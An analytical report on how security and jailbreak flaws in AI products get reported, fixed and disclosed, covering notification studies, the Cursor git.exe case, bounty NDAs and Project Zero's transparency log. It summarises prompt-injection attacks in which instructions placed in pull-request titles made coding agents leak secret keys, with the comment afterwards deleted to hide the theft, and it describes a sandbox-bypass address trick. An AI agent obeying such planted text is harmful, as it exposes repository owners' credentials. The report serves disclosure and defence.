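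The flaws were also unusually easy to fix, and publicity probably helped. DeepSeek and Moltbook were in the news when the reports arrived, and Paradox.ai's customer was McDonald's, so staff at all three had reason to watch for trouble and to expect journalists to notice it. WotNot, a much less famous chatbot company, took over two months to close its open storage, even though a news outlet had sent the warning.

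Earlier experiments also suggest that publicity matters. *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, by Hennig, Veit and colleagues, reviews studies of warnings sent to website owners about security problems. About 57% of owners fixed Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in encryption software, after a warning. In another study, 90% replaced security certificates that browsers were about to stop trusting, and owners who had received no warning did about as well. The researchers behind both studies thought the prominence of the problems had a lot to do with these high rates, whereas most private reports concern a flaw that nobody else has heard of.

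### Flaws that take longer to fix than to report

A vendor that reads a jailbreak report within minutes may still need weeks to deal with it. Its staff have to reproduce the jailbreak, then build and test a filter or retrain the model. If they build a filter, they need to train it on variations of the reported text, or it may block only one wording.

OpenAI's work with government testers shows how much the speed of a fix depends on the type of flaw. OpenAI fixed the security holes in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, but the work on biological safeguards lasted months. The comparison is not exact because the biological work covered many reports, but the testers lost no time looking for a contact in either case.

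Anthropic had even more reason to hurry when Amazon's jailbreak led the government to restrict Claude Fable 5. The restrictions still lasted more than two weeks, though talks with the government may have taken some of that time.

Some reporters make allowances for this. Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* accepts a filter or a change to the model's standing instructions as a fix for an AI flaw, without requiring changes to the model itself. Mindgard judges the fix by how well it holds up, and may treat the flaw as still open if a slight rewording gets past it. It will also consider giving a vendor extra time to retrain a model if the vendor protects users with a filter or something similar in the meantime.

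This makes it harder to say how long a fix took. Wiz could see from outside that DeepSeek's database was no longer open, but someone who retries a jailbreak and gets a refusal can't be sure whether the vendor has blocked the technique or the model happened to refuse that time. They would have to try it repeatedly, with different wordings, and could still miss one that works.

### What happened when researchers sent thousands of warnings

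The large experiments avoid the bias towards famous cases because the researchers counted every message they sent, including those that achieved nothing. They also left a control group of owners uninformed, since many sites get fixed through routine updates even if nobody contacts the owner.

Most of these experiments concerned known problems in systems that their owners had failed to update or configure properly. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) calls reporting such problems vulnerability notification, to distinguish it from disclosing a newly discovered flaw. An AI researcher is usually reporting a new flaw to one company, so the results are only a rough guide. But a message can fail in the same ways in both situations, for example by going to an address that doesn't exist.

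Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, warned thousands of network operators about industrial control systems open to the internet, gaps in firewalls, and servers that attackers could use to flood other networks with traffic. They compared contacting operators directly with going through national computer emergency response teams (CERTs) or the US CERT. Detailed messages sent directly to operators worked best. Two days after the firewall warnings, 9.8% of operators who had received such a message had fixed at least one machine, compared with 3.1% of those the researchers tried to reach through national CERTs and 1.4% of those they tried to reach through the US CERT.

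Even the best approach got no more than 18% of recipients to act within two weeks, and none had much effect on the servers that attackers could use for flooding. Firewall operators who received a warning fixed their machines faster than those who didn't, but only for about the first five days. A second warning a month later made no difference. Messages that work therefore seem to work quickly, so a long silence is a reason to try someone else.

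*Hey, You Have a Problem*, by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, describes a similar experiment on more than 44,000 vulnerable websites in January and February 2016. The researchers divided the sites into five equal groups and sent notices about four of them, using a different kind of contact for each group. Recipients got two reminders and could open a detailed report online or request it by email. Most sites had known flaws in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, and their owners could fix them by updating it. A smaller set of heavily visited sites had newly found flaws that let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. The owners of those sites had to develop a fix themselves or get one from whoever had supplied the faulty code.

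| Who received the warning | Sites with known WordPress flaws fixed | Sites with newly found flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed addresses such as info@ and security@ | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| The contact registered for the domain name | 26.5% | 11.4% |
| The hosting company | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| Coordinators such as national CERTs | 25.9% | 16.8% |
| Nobody (control group) | 23.3% | 2.2% |

For the WordPress flaws, a warning raised the share of sites that became safe by only two or three percentage points. Warnings made much more difference for the newly found flaws, which the owners probably hadn't known about. That is closer to reporting a new AI vulnerability. But each group had only 185 sites with these flaws, and nine sites across three of the groups became safe on the same day because a supplier fixed a component they shared. None of the nine was in the control group, so by chance the warnings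 looked somewhat more effective than they were.

The main problem was getting anyone to read the reports. Recipients opened only 2,064 of 35,832 (5.8%), and they fixed the flaw in about 40% of the cases where they opened the report. For half of the WordPress sites that Stock and colleagues tried to reach through guessed addresses, every message bounced. The five largest hosting companies, which were responsible for 2,082 of the vulnerable sites, didn't open any reports.

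Coordinators were easier to reach, but they took longer to pass reports on. One large national CERT sent its warnings only on Mondays, so a report that arrived on a Thursday waited four days. Coordinators had the best result for newly found flaws in this experiment but a poor one in Li and colleagues' study, which suggests that the result depends heavily on which coordinator gets the report.

### Trying the telephone, letters and social media

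In 2017 the same group (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, *Didn't You Hear Me?*) tested whether other channels would work better than email. They first emailed warnings to the owners of most of the more than 24,000 websites in the study. Some sites had outdated versions of WordPress. The others had left a folder containing their source code history open to the public, which could reveal passwords. After six weeks, about 24% of the emailed sites with exposed folders had fixed the problem, compared with 13% of those that weren't emailed. For WordPress sites, the figures were 17% and 14%.

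Fewer than 2% of sites opened a message sent to security@, the lowest rate of any guessed address. The rate was 8% or 9% for info@ and 13% to 16% for the registered contact. In the first round, 85% of the messages to security@ bounced. A vendor that publishes a security@ address presumably has a working mailbox, but someone guessing an address should try others too.

The researchers also tried a friendly first message that asked only for the right contact. This keeps the details from unknown recipients but gives them nothing to act on. Among sites with exposed folders, 13% of those that got this message obtained the full report, slightly more than for any other version. But only 20% fixed the problem, compared with 26% of those that got a plain message describing it. The group was small, so the difference may be partly chance. It would make sense, though, because some owners fixed the problem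 after reading the description in the email, without opening the report.

The researchers then sampled sites that had not reacted to any of this and approached each one by a different route, chosen at random. On social media, they used two of their own established accounts so that recipients could see who they were. The table combines the results for both kinds of site.

| Route | Sites contacted | Opened the report | Fixed the flaw afterwards |
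|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 46 | 8 (17%) | 4 |
| Letter | 67 | 10 (15%) | 6 |
| Social media | 91 | 12 (13%) | 4 |
| Form on the website | 69 | 8 (12%) | 5 |
| Email address found on the website | 91 | 0 | 0 |

This is the closest thing to a measured test of personal routes, and the results are modest. All the other routes did better than another email, but email was at a disadvantage because these owners had already ignored it or never seen it. The numbers are too small to show whether a phone call works better than a letter. The work took about 60 hours and led to 19 repairs. Stock and colleagues concluded that this was too much work for large campaigns, but a researcher with one serious flaw to report can easily spend an afternoon on the phone.

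### Does it matter who sends the warning?

Some owners who answered Stock and colleagues' survey said they hadn't trusted the message because they didn't know the sender. One "had to google you to know it was not phishing". Several had found the warning in their spam folder. Hennig and colleagues tested whether the sender mattered, using 581 German websites that attackers had broken into. A university, a hosting company or the German government's CERT sent the warnings. Owners who got a warning were significantly more likely to clean up their sites, but who sent it made no significant difference. Of those who got one, 58% still didn't fix the problem. The researchers interviewed 42 of these owners, and many said they had overlooked the message or taken it for spam.

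This seems to conflict with the experience of researchers such as Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who needed contacts inside AI labs to get attention, but none of the senders in the German experiment knew the recipients personally. People tend to open messages from friends, and an institution's good reputation does little if nobody opens its message. The sender's power over the recipient may matter too. In an earlier study that Hennig and colleagues review, warnings that mentioned fines significantly increased the number of owners who fixed a privacy problem.

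Two recent studies found that private reports often fail. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) looked for externally visible weaknesses at 129 organisations, and the researchers sent private reports covering 40 of them in March. Eight months later, organisations had fixed about half of the critical and serious problems, whether or not they had received a report. With only 40 organisations in one group, a small benefit would have been hard to detect. A trade newspaper summarised the study in April, which may have prompted some of the organisations without reports to check their systems. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that one private email is enough.

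*The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) covers services that exposed users' data through links in text messages. The researchers tried to tell the companies, but got no response about 132 web domains and couldn't reach anyone about another 27. One provider said it had been "overwhelmed with the volume of scam bug reports" and had assumed theirs was a scam too, although the researchers included steps to reproduce each flaw and a video or other evidence. Another service had published an encryption key for secure reports, but the key had expired almost three years earlier.

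An AI vendor should be easier to persuade to act than the average website owner. In Stock and colleagues' survey, just over half of the sites had only one person to deal with security problems. A carefully written report about one company's product is also more convincing than one of thousands of nearly identical emails. But AI vendors now receive large numbers of automated reports, so they may be increasingly likely to overlook a stranger's message.

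There is less systematic evidence about AI vendors. In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published flaws in AI agents on his blog, Embrace the Red, including several in OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and the coding agent Devin. Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) explains that vendors had fixed many of them after private reports, and that Rehberger also wanted to push unresponsive vendors to act by exposing them. A year later, researchers described eight ways a malicious code project could make seven AI coding agents run an attacker's commands. Four of the eight flaws were still unpatched when they became public, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026). The researchers chose what to publish in both cases, so these collections can't give a typical response rate, but they do show that AI companies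 leave some ordinary security holes open after researchers have found them.

### Cursor: a quick reply and a slow fix

Getting a reply achieved little in the Cursor case. Mindgard's appeal on LinkedIn reached the security chief within two days, and HackerOne reopened the report in January after Mindgard challenged its decision to close it. But Cursor then stopped replying, and Mindgard published the flaw in July 2026, 211 days after its first email.

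The flaw was simple. Cursor runs Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to their code, in the background. On Windows, it looked for git.exe in several places, including the project folder the user had just opened. An attacker could put a malicious program with that name in a project and wait for someone to open it. Mindgard demonstrated this safely with a copy of the Windows calculator renamed git.exe. Cursor kept opening new calculators for as long as the project stayed open.

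Technical difficulty therefore can't easily explain the delay. This was an ordinary security hole in an AI product, with no model to retrain. Cursor also had plenty of chances to include a fix, since it released at least 70 new versions in the meantime. (Mindgard gives that figure in one place and more than 197 in another.)

Cursor replied in a forum post, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, explaining that it had ruled Mindgard's report out of scope because customers are responsible for deciding which projects they open. It noted that the flaw affected only Windows users who opened a folder that already contained the malicious file. Cursor also has a setting, Workspace Trust, that customers can turn on to stop unfamiliar projects from running code automatically. The company acknowledged that it had not replied to Mindgard promptly and said it was changing its process.

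Cursor was right that an attacker couldn't directly attack any user's computer. But programmers often download strangers' projects to try them out, and they don't expect looking at a project to run a program hidden inside it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), the public record of the flaw, rates its severity as high, at 8.7 out of 10. Also, the scope of a bounty should determine only whether the vendor pays, so Cursor could have refused payment in January and still fixed the flaw.

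Cursor eventually fixed the flaw. In August 2026 it added a note that its editor now finds Git by a checked path and ignores any copy in the open folder, and it told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. The exact date of the fix is unclear. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability*, reports that Cursor patched the flaw shortly before Mindgard published, but Mindgard wrote that the latest version it had tested was still vulnerable. Both could be true if Cursor released the patch after Mindgard's last test.

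The uncertainty about the date also makes it harder to judge what publication achieved. If the patch came first, publication can't have caused it, though Cursor may have expected Mindgard to publish soon. Publication clearly produced an explanation, which seven months of private messages had not. A user then asked on the forum for a public advisory and a clearer process for future flaws. Cursor replied in *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, confirming the fix and calling the criticism of its communication "fair feedback".

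Cursor fixed another flaw much faster, in three days, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*. The flaw let a project run commands before the user had agreed to trust it. After the fix, Cursor closed the report as "informative", the same label that HackerOne had at first given Mindgard's report. A reporter who gets this label can't assume that the vendor has done nothing, and has to retest the product to find out.

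### How long reporters wait

Organisations that report many flaws usually publish rules for handling vendors that don't reply. Mindgard asks vendors to acknowledge a report within seven days. If a vendor hasn't done so after at least three attempts by different methods over at least 30 days, Mindgard moves towards publishing and may bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC. HiddenLayer, another AI security company, considers a vendor unresponsive after 15 days.

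| Reporter | Usual wait before publishing | If the vendor doesn't answer | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindgard | 90 days | 30 days | Usually up to 30 days at a time, if the vendor shows progress |
| HiddenLayer | 60 days | 45 days | 30 days in special circumstances |
| Transluce, security vulnerabilities | Up to 60 days for public systems | Up to 60 days | By agreement, if the vendor is making a real effort |
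| Transluce, behavioural flaws | Decided case by case | Decided case by case | Decided case by case |
| OpenAI, flaws in other companies' software | No fixed time, and usually only with the vendor's consent | May publish without consent | At OpenAI's discretion |

Mindgard and HiddenLayer publish sooner when a vendor ignores them, which gives the vendor a reason to reply. But a vendor can get the longer deadline by acknowledging the report, and then do nothing. Cursor did roughly this, intentionally or not. Mindgard waited more than twice its usual 90 days, which was generous to Cursor but left users unknowingly exposed. A deadline puts less pressure on vendors if they learn that the reporter will let it pass.

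HiddenLayer gives vendors 60 days, but asks people who find flaws in its own products to give it at least 90 days' notice before telling anyone else. Most companies would probably also prefer to get more time than they give, which is a good reason not to let the vendor alone decide how long an embargo lasts.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers conventional flaws that OpenAI finds in other companies' software, often with AI tools. A security engineer checks each report before OpenAI sends it, preferably to the vendor's security address. OpenAI generally won't take part in bounty programmes. It doesn't commit to a publication date, but it may publish without the vendor's consent if it can't reach the vendor, if the vendor hasn't acted with proper diligence, or if attackers are already using the flaw. It may also inform CERTs or government agencies.

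This flexibility suits an organisation that finds flaws in large numbers and can't follow up with every maintainer. A fixed deadline could also force maintainers to rush, and many of them are volunteers. But without a deadline, vendors can't plan their work, and users have no assurance that they will ever hear about a flaw. OpenAI can also rely on its reputation to get an answer, while an unknown researcher who leaves the date open has much less leverage.

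For behavioural flaws, such as a chatbot that manipulates its users, Transluce considers whether people could use the information to choose a safer product, and whether it would much help anyone with bad intentions. Keeping quiet about a manipulative chatbot for 60 days protects hardly anyone, because the harm comes from normal use, not from attackers learning about the flaw. Waiting makes more sense for a jailbreak, which is dangerous mainly when people know how it works.

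### Publishing as a last resort

Publishing a flaw puts pressure on the vendor but also alerts attackers. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) describes a scenario in which researchers find a flaw in a product from an industry where companies usually ignore private warnings until attackers strike or the public complains. The researchers don't know whether this company would do the same. A private report would only leave users exposed for longer if the company ignored it, but publishing at once would endanger people if the company would have acted on a private report to protect them.

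A deadline lets researchers handle this uncertainty without guessing. They should state the date in their first message so that the vendor has a reason to hurry.

The case for publishing is strongest when users can protect themselves. Mindgard told companies how to stop Windows from running git.exe inside project folders, and advised individuals to open unfamiliar projects only in an isolated environment. Users couldn't take these precautions while the flaw was secret. Secrecy also offered limited protection, because the trick was simple enough that attackers might well have found it already. But Mindgard also gave a working method to anyone who hadn't thought of it, and many of the product's users, who reportedly numbered more than seven million, would never read the warning.

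Attackers also seem to be getting faster. The Next Web reports that the median time from a CVE's publication to the first known attacks fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. These figures cover only flaws that attackers used, so they don't show how likely an attack is. But a vendor that starts work only after publication has less time than it used to. A researcher can reduce the danger by choosing limited disclosure and holding back the full method at first.

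A universal jailbreak is a much harder case because users can't install anything to protect themselves, and the likely victims may never have used the product. Anyone who copies the text could use it the same day, while the vendor might need weeks to build a good filter. Even a vendor's silence wouldn't justify posting a jailbreak that extracts instructions for a biological weapon. Transluce makes an exception to its usual practice for details like these, and may tell the developer more than it tells the public. It may also warn other developers whose models could have the same weakness.

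The researcher can still publish which model is affected, what kind of harm the jailbreak allows and when the vendor received the report. This puts some pressure on the vendor, because journalists and customers can ask what it has done. Cursor faced more pressure, because anyone with a Windows computer could rename the calculator program and see the problem.

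## What record does a private report leave, and who can check it?

A private report usually leaves a record that only the reporter and the vendor can read. If they later disagree about when the vendor learned of a flaw or how dangerous it was, nobody else can judge unless one of them publishes the correspondence. Formal programmes keep better records than personal routes, but most of those records are private too, and the strictest bounty programmes forbid reporters from publishing their own.

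### What each route leaves behind

To hold a vendor to account, outsiders need dated proof that it received the report. Otherwise a vendor that ignored a warning for six months can claim it heard about the flaw last week. Outsiders also need to know how serious the vendor thought the flaw was, and why, so that an independent expert can disagree. Users need a notice if they have to install an update or if someone may have taken their data. Engineers elsewhere can learn from the flaw only if a public entry, such as a CVE record, describes it.

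A direct message provides some proof of when a report was sent and little else. The sender and recipient both have a copy, but screenshots are easy to fake, and a message to one employee doesn't prove that the company knew. Outsiders can follow the Moltbook and Cursor cases closely only because Wiz and Mindgard published logs of their contacts. Cursor then answered Mindgard in public and accepted part of the criticism, which makes Mindgard's log more credible.

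A safety mailbox leaves a slightly better record if it sends an automated reply, as xAI's did to Barton-Cooper, because the reply comes from the vendor's own system.

A formal programme normally gives each report a number and records when its status changes. If a platform such as HackerOne hosts the programme, a third party also holds the record, so neither the reporter nor the vendor can easily alter it. The reporter often sees a severity rating too. But the public usually can't see the record, and the vendor can close the report without telling users anything.

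| Route | Proof of date | Severity judgement | Notice to users | Public entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct message | Copies held by two people | Rarely any | Vendor's choice | Only if one side publishes |
| Safety mailbox | Sent email, perhaps an automated reply | Rarely one the reporter sees | Vendor's choice | Only if one side publishes |
| Formal programme | Numbered, dated ticket | Often a rating, seen by both sides | Vendor's choice | A CVE or advisory for some security holes |
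| Bounty with an NDA | Ticket the reporter may not show to others | Vendor's, by unpublished criteria | Vendor's choice | Only with the vendor's consent |

### Why fixes to hosted services leave so little trace

When a vendor repairs a service that runs on its own servers, every user gets the repair at once without installing anything, so the vendor may see no reason to announce it. Outsiders can't compare the old code with the new, as they often can with software they have downloaded. If the repair is a new filter on a chatbot, the only visible sign may be that the chatbot refuses a request it used to answer.

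Users may still need to know about a vulnerability after it is repaired. The repair protects them from future attacks, but someone whose secret key was in an exposed database has to replace the key, because an attacker may have copied it before the repair.

The CVE system developed around software that customers install, where an identifier helps them check whether they have a faulty version. For years its rules excluded services that ran only on the vendor's computers. Vendors may now assign identifiers to flaws in such services, but they have a lot of discretion over whether to do so. The record can carry a tag marking the product as exclusively hosted.

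OpenAI uses that discretion to cover its services as well as its products. However, its policy applies only to flaws found outside its standard internal security processes, so its staff can find and fix a flaw through those processes without creating a CVE. The policy also excludes jailbreaks, so they leave no CVE.

### Bounties paid without a warning to users

Three vendors paid the same researcher for reporting prompt injections in 2025 and 2026 but issued neither a CVE nor a public advisory, as Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*. The researcher, Aonan Guan, began with Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that runs automatically on GitHub when someone proposes a change to a code project and checks the change for security problems. Guan wrote instructions into the title of a proposed change, and Claude carried them out and posted the result as a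 comment on the project page.

Guan reported this through HackerOne in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the trick could also steal secret keys, and Guan showed that it could. An attacker could then have changed the title to something like "fix typo" and deleted Claude's comment, leaving the project's owner with little sign of a theft. Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University later made similar attacks work against Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

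The companies judged the problem differently. Anthropic rated it critical, raised its score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, and paid $100. Google paid $1,337. GitHub first called it a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, GitHub classed it as a known architectural limitation. Some of the difference is reasonable, since a victim had to assign the attacker's text to Copilot before the attack could start, while the other two tools started automatically. But the public can compare the three judgements only because Guan published them.

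Anthropic added a warning to the documentation that the tool was "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted changes. This helps people who read the documentation during setup, but someone who installed the tool months earlier has little reason to look again. Guan told Lyons that some users had set their projects to keep running a vulnerable version, and that without an advisory "those users may never know they are vulnerable".

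A warning is more important when a repair is only partial, because users who know that updating won't fully protect them can keep secret keys away from the tool. The vendors could argue that an advisory normally tells people which version is safe, and that no version is safe if the weakness is part of the design. Guan's account of the repairs supports this. He told SecurityWeek that Google had added protective wording to the model's instructions and Anthropic had blocked one command, and that the attack on Anthropic's tool still worked in principle, though he hadn't tried a full bypass.

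### A fix that "anyone can view"

The next dispute concerned Claude Code itself, which people install on their own computers. Its sandbox can limit which websites the program contacts, but Guan found that a specially written address could bypass this limit. The filter allowed the address because it ended in an approved name such as google.com, but the operating system stopped reading at a hidden character in the middle and connected to the attacker's site instead. An attacker who also used a prompt injection could have sent a programmer's passwords and code to a site of their choice.

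Guan reported the flaw on 3 April 2026, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its team had already found the flaw, put the fix in a public code repository on 27 March and shipped it on 31 March (*Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*). Guan doesn't dispute those dates, according to *Even Claude agrees* (2026). Good records therefore established that Anthropic came first.

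They didn't settle Guan's main complaint, that Anthropic assigned no CVE and left the flaw out of its release notes. The sandbox had been vulnerable since it became generally available in October 2025. A spokesperson replied that "anyone can view" the change in the public repository. But few users read code repositories, and attackers do. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, regards a public patch as usually equivalent to publishing the flaw, even if it isn't labeled as a security fix. It explains that attackers have good reason to study patches and that defenders can rarely put in the same effort (Google Project Zero, 2019). An unannounced patch can therefore alert attackers to a flaw before users know they need to install the fix.

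Users can also miss a CVE for a flaw that affects them. Another researcher had found that the same sandbox treated a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic as permission to allow all of it. That flaw got a CVE, but the record named a software library inside Claude Code that, according to Guan, most users of the product have never heard of.

Anthropic doesn't routinely hide flaws in Claude Code. On 21 April, three weeks after the unannounced repair, a public advisory appeared for a different sandbox escape, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) lists under Claude Code's name. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic assigned another CVE for a later prompt injection that let attackers run code and steal credentials. Because disclosure is inconsistent, users can't take the absence of a CVE as a sign that their version is safe.

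Other organisations partly filled the gap. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency response team, published *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, which cites SecurityWeek's article and tells users to update. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents also has an entry on the flaw, *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026). But both depended on Guan going public. The OECD entry, which has an AI-generated summary, also wrongly credits Guan with discovering both sandbox flaws, when another researcher found one of them. It states that Anthropic issued no advisories, although the flaw found by the other researcher has a CVE. A record that the vendor writes and the reporter can check would be more reliable than one assembled from news articles.

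### Bounties that forbid publication

Outsiders can check even less in the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties for jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) placed all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under an NDA. When OpenAI turned this into a continuing private programme in July, it kept the NDA requirement but didn't specify in the announcement what the agreement covers. Anthropic's terms, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave quoted in August, forbid participants from revealing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without express consent.

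The word "communications" means that a participant may hold a dated ticket and a reply proving that OpenAI knew of the problem, yet be unable to show them to anyone. In Anthropic's terms, "even resolved ones" means that participants must stay silent even after a vulnerability is fixed.

OpenAI's rules for ordinary security holes have been less strict. In a 2024 version of its security bounty rules, the company asked researchers to keep details confidential until it authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days of the report. The July announcement of the biology programme contains no such target.

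OpenAI also gives itself more freedom to publish when it finds flaws in other companies' software than it gives participants in its biology bounty. Under its outbound policy, a manager keeps records of each disclosure, and OpenAI may go public if it and the vendor materially disagree about severity or repairs. A bounty participant who thinks OpenAI has underrated a jailbreak can't go public. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the outbound policy covers conventional flaws and a weapons jailbreak can be far more dangerous to publish. That danger justifies withholding the jailbreak, but it is a poor reason to hide the date of the report or the fact that the two sides disagreed.

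It is also unclear whether a participant may warn a second vendor whose model has the same weakness. Read literally, Anthropic's ban on disclosure "outside of the Program" would cover a private email to OpenAI's safety team. Under OpenAI's terms, a researcher might argue that a test on a rival's model is not a finding about OpenAI, but the NDA would still cover the prompt. A cautious researcher would have to ask the first vendor for consent, and that vendor has little commercial reason to hurry with an answer that mainly helps a competitor.

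Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X instead of signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They also cite critical comments about OpenAI's biology bounty on the forum Hacker News, where one person with relevant interests wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, particularly when the organisation may not pay. None of this shows how many capable testers stay away, because people who sign without complaint don't post about it, and the NDA may forbid them to.

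### What secrecy protects, and for how long

The case for keeping a jailbreak secret is strong while it still works, because people could use it to do harm. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning attacks.

Some secrecy may still be necessary after the repair. Detailed instructions for a weapon remain dangerous after the model stops giving them, and the prompt that produced them may also work on other companies' models. But an NDA that keeps those companies from hearing about the prompt makes the risk to their models worse.

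Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA. It would cover harmful answers and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the vendor had fixed the flaw or a reasonable period had passed. They could also inform governments and any other vendor whose models the jailbreak affects.

Publishing only a general description would preserve most of the benefits of secrecy, but it is hard to tell when a description is detailed enough to use. If a jailbreak combines a few well-known tricks, a skilled reader may be able to rebuild it from their names alone. The vendor could review the text before publication and remove dangerous details, with a time limit so that the review doesn't become another indefinite embargo.

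Another objection is that each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Google Project Zero generally declines to share its reports with third parties under embargo, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. Its experience is less relevant here, because the third parties that ask it for reports are often waiting for someone else's fix, whereas a second AI vendor has its own model to protect and can start fixing it immediately.

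Anthropic already allows more openness about cyber jailbreaks. Its programme for Claude Fable 5 requires no NDA, and participants may publish after agreeing the timing with the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast with its weapons bounty to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the US government's restrictions on Fable 5. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the two fields also carry different risks. A company can patch software after an attacker learns of a flaw, but it can't make someone forget how to make a pathogen. That explains why Anthropic might keep the answers secret permanently, but not why a participant should need consent to mention a jailbreak it has already fixed.

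### Vendors grade the reports themselves

Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that participants in these bounties can't see the rubric the company uses to grade them. OpenAI does publish its standard for the top reward. Its April terms required a single prompt to get answers to all five of its biology questions, from a fresh chat and without triggering moderation. Participants still can't tell how OpenAI decides whether an answer is detailed or accurate enough to count, and rewards for partial success are at OpenAI's discretion.

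This matters more under an NDA. A researcher who thinks a public programme has rejected a good report can publish it and let others judge, as Mindgard did with Cursor. A researcher in the biology programme has nobody to appeal to and can't submit the evidence elsewhere.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want vendors to publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert in the field to apply. Ideally, an independent expert would hear appeals. The vendor's leaders could overrule the expert, but they would have to sign off on each decision to do so, and published statistics would include the number of times they did. This would let outsiders see if a company regularly downgraded reports, without revealing any jailbreaks. A rubric for biological weapons could help an attacker if it explained which missing details make an answer useless, so a public version would need to describe levels of help without giving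 worked examples.

### Do vendors stay silent because they fear lawsuits?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that vendors leave jailbreak reports unanswered because an acknowledgement could later help someone sue them. The legal scholars they cite wrote that a developer may avoid documenting its own model's risks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave extend this idea to messages from strangers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have fairly good evidence that companies worry about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, which its spokesperson called a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and OpenAI backed away after a public outcry. But a company that wants protection from lawsuits may still respond to reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite no internal message, former employee or court case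 showing that a vendor ignored a report for legal reasons, so they are arguing from companies' incentives.

How vendors treat other reports also counts against it. A security hole that exposes customers' data can easily lead to lawsuits, yet xAI, which sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply, offered to pay for reports of such holes. OpenAI and Anthropic even invite people to send them the most dangerous jailbreaks, which creates the kind of record a plaintiff would want. Their NDAs may keep that record from the press, but a court can generally order a company to produce documents despite a confidentiality agreement.

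Fear of liability could still influence what vendors write. A lawyer might advise staff to thank the reporter without agreeing that the flaw is serious, or to keep the severity rating vague. Such a reply would be hard to tell from honest disagreement, which is another reason to publish the criteria.

### Announcing the report without the flaw

A reporter can disclose that a private report exists while keeping its contents secret. Project Zero has tried this on a large scale since July 2025. About a week after it reports a flaw, it publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date its 90-day deadline expires. Willis (2025), writing for the team, calls this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", because it includes no technical details.

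Project Zero's main aim with early notices was to help companies that build on other companies' components. For example, a supplier may fix a chip driver long before a phone maker includes the fix in an update. An early notice lets the phone maker ask the supplier about the coming fix. Companies that build on another company's AI model could use such notices in the same way.

Google Project Zero adopted the policy because its researchers were disappointed with fully private reporting. Before Project Zero, they had let vendors set the timetable for more than a decade. Google Project Zero recalls that many fixes took over six months and some never came. Under its deadlines, vendors fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time, including some that got a short extension. Project Zero is a famous team backed by Google, so an independent researcher can't count on the same response. The team could calculate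 this rate only because it had recorded every report and its outcome.

Google Project Zero's public log also lets outsiders hold Google to account. The 3 November 2026 version of *Reporting Transparency* listed 44 reports still within their deadline and six that had passed it without a fix. Five of those six concerned Android or Pixel phones, which are Google's own products, and the oldest dated from 17 March. Anyone can see this without knowing what the flaws are. The log is less useful for tracking when repairs reach users, because only 11 of the 57 fixed reports give the date the first user's device received the repair.

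Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives a mixed view of the trial. One weakness is that the notices don't indicate severity, so readers can't tell an emergency from a minor bug. Willis also concedes that a vendor no other companies depend on may get unwelcome attention for a problem only it can solve.

Whether a notice helps attackers depends on the flaw. Project Zero argues that all complex software has flaws, so an attacker learns little from hearing that a large product has one more. This is also true of jailbreaks, since anyone who wants to misuse a chatbot already assumes that some exist. It is less true of a careless security hole at a small company. Wiz found DeepSeek's open database within minutes of looking, and a public notice that DeepSeek had a serious hole would have encouraged others to look. In such cases, the reporter should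 wait for the repair and publish the dates afterwards.

A log of jailbreak reports should name the model version, because the vendor may replace the model before the deadline. Instead of marking a flaw "fixed", the log could give the date of the vendor's repair and the result of the reporter's latest test, since the flaw may return with slightly different wording. Participants in the biology bounties would need an exception to their NDAs to contribute even a date.

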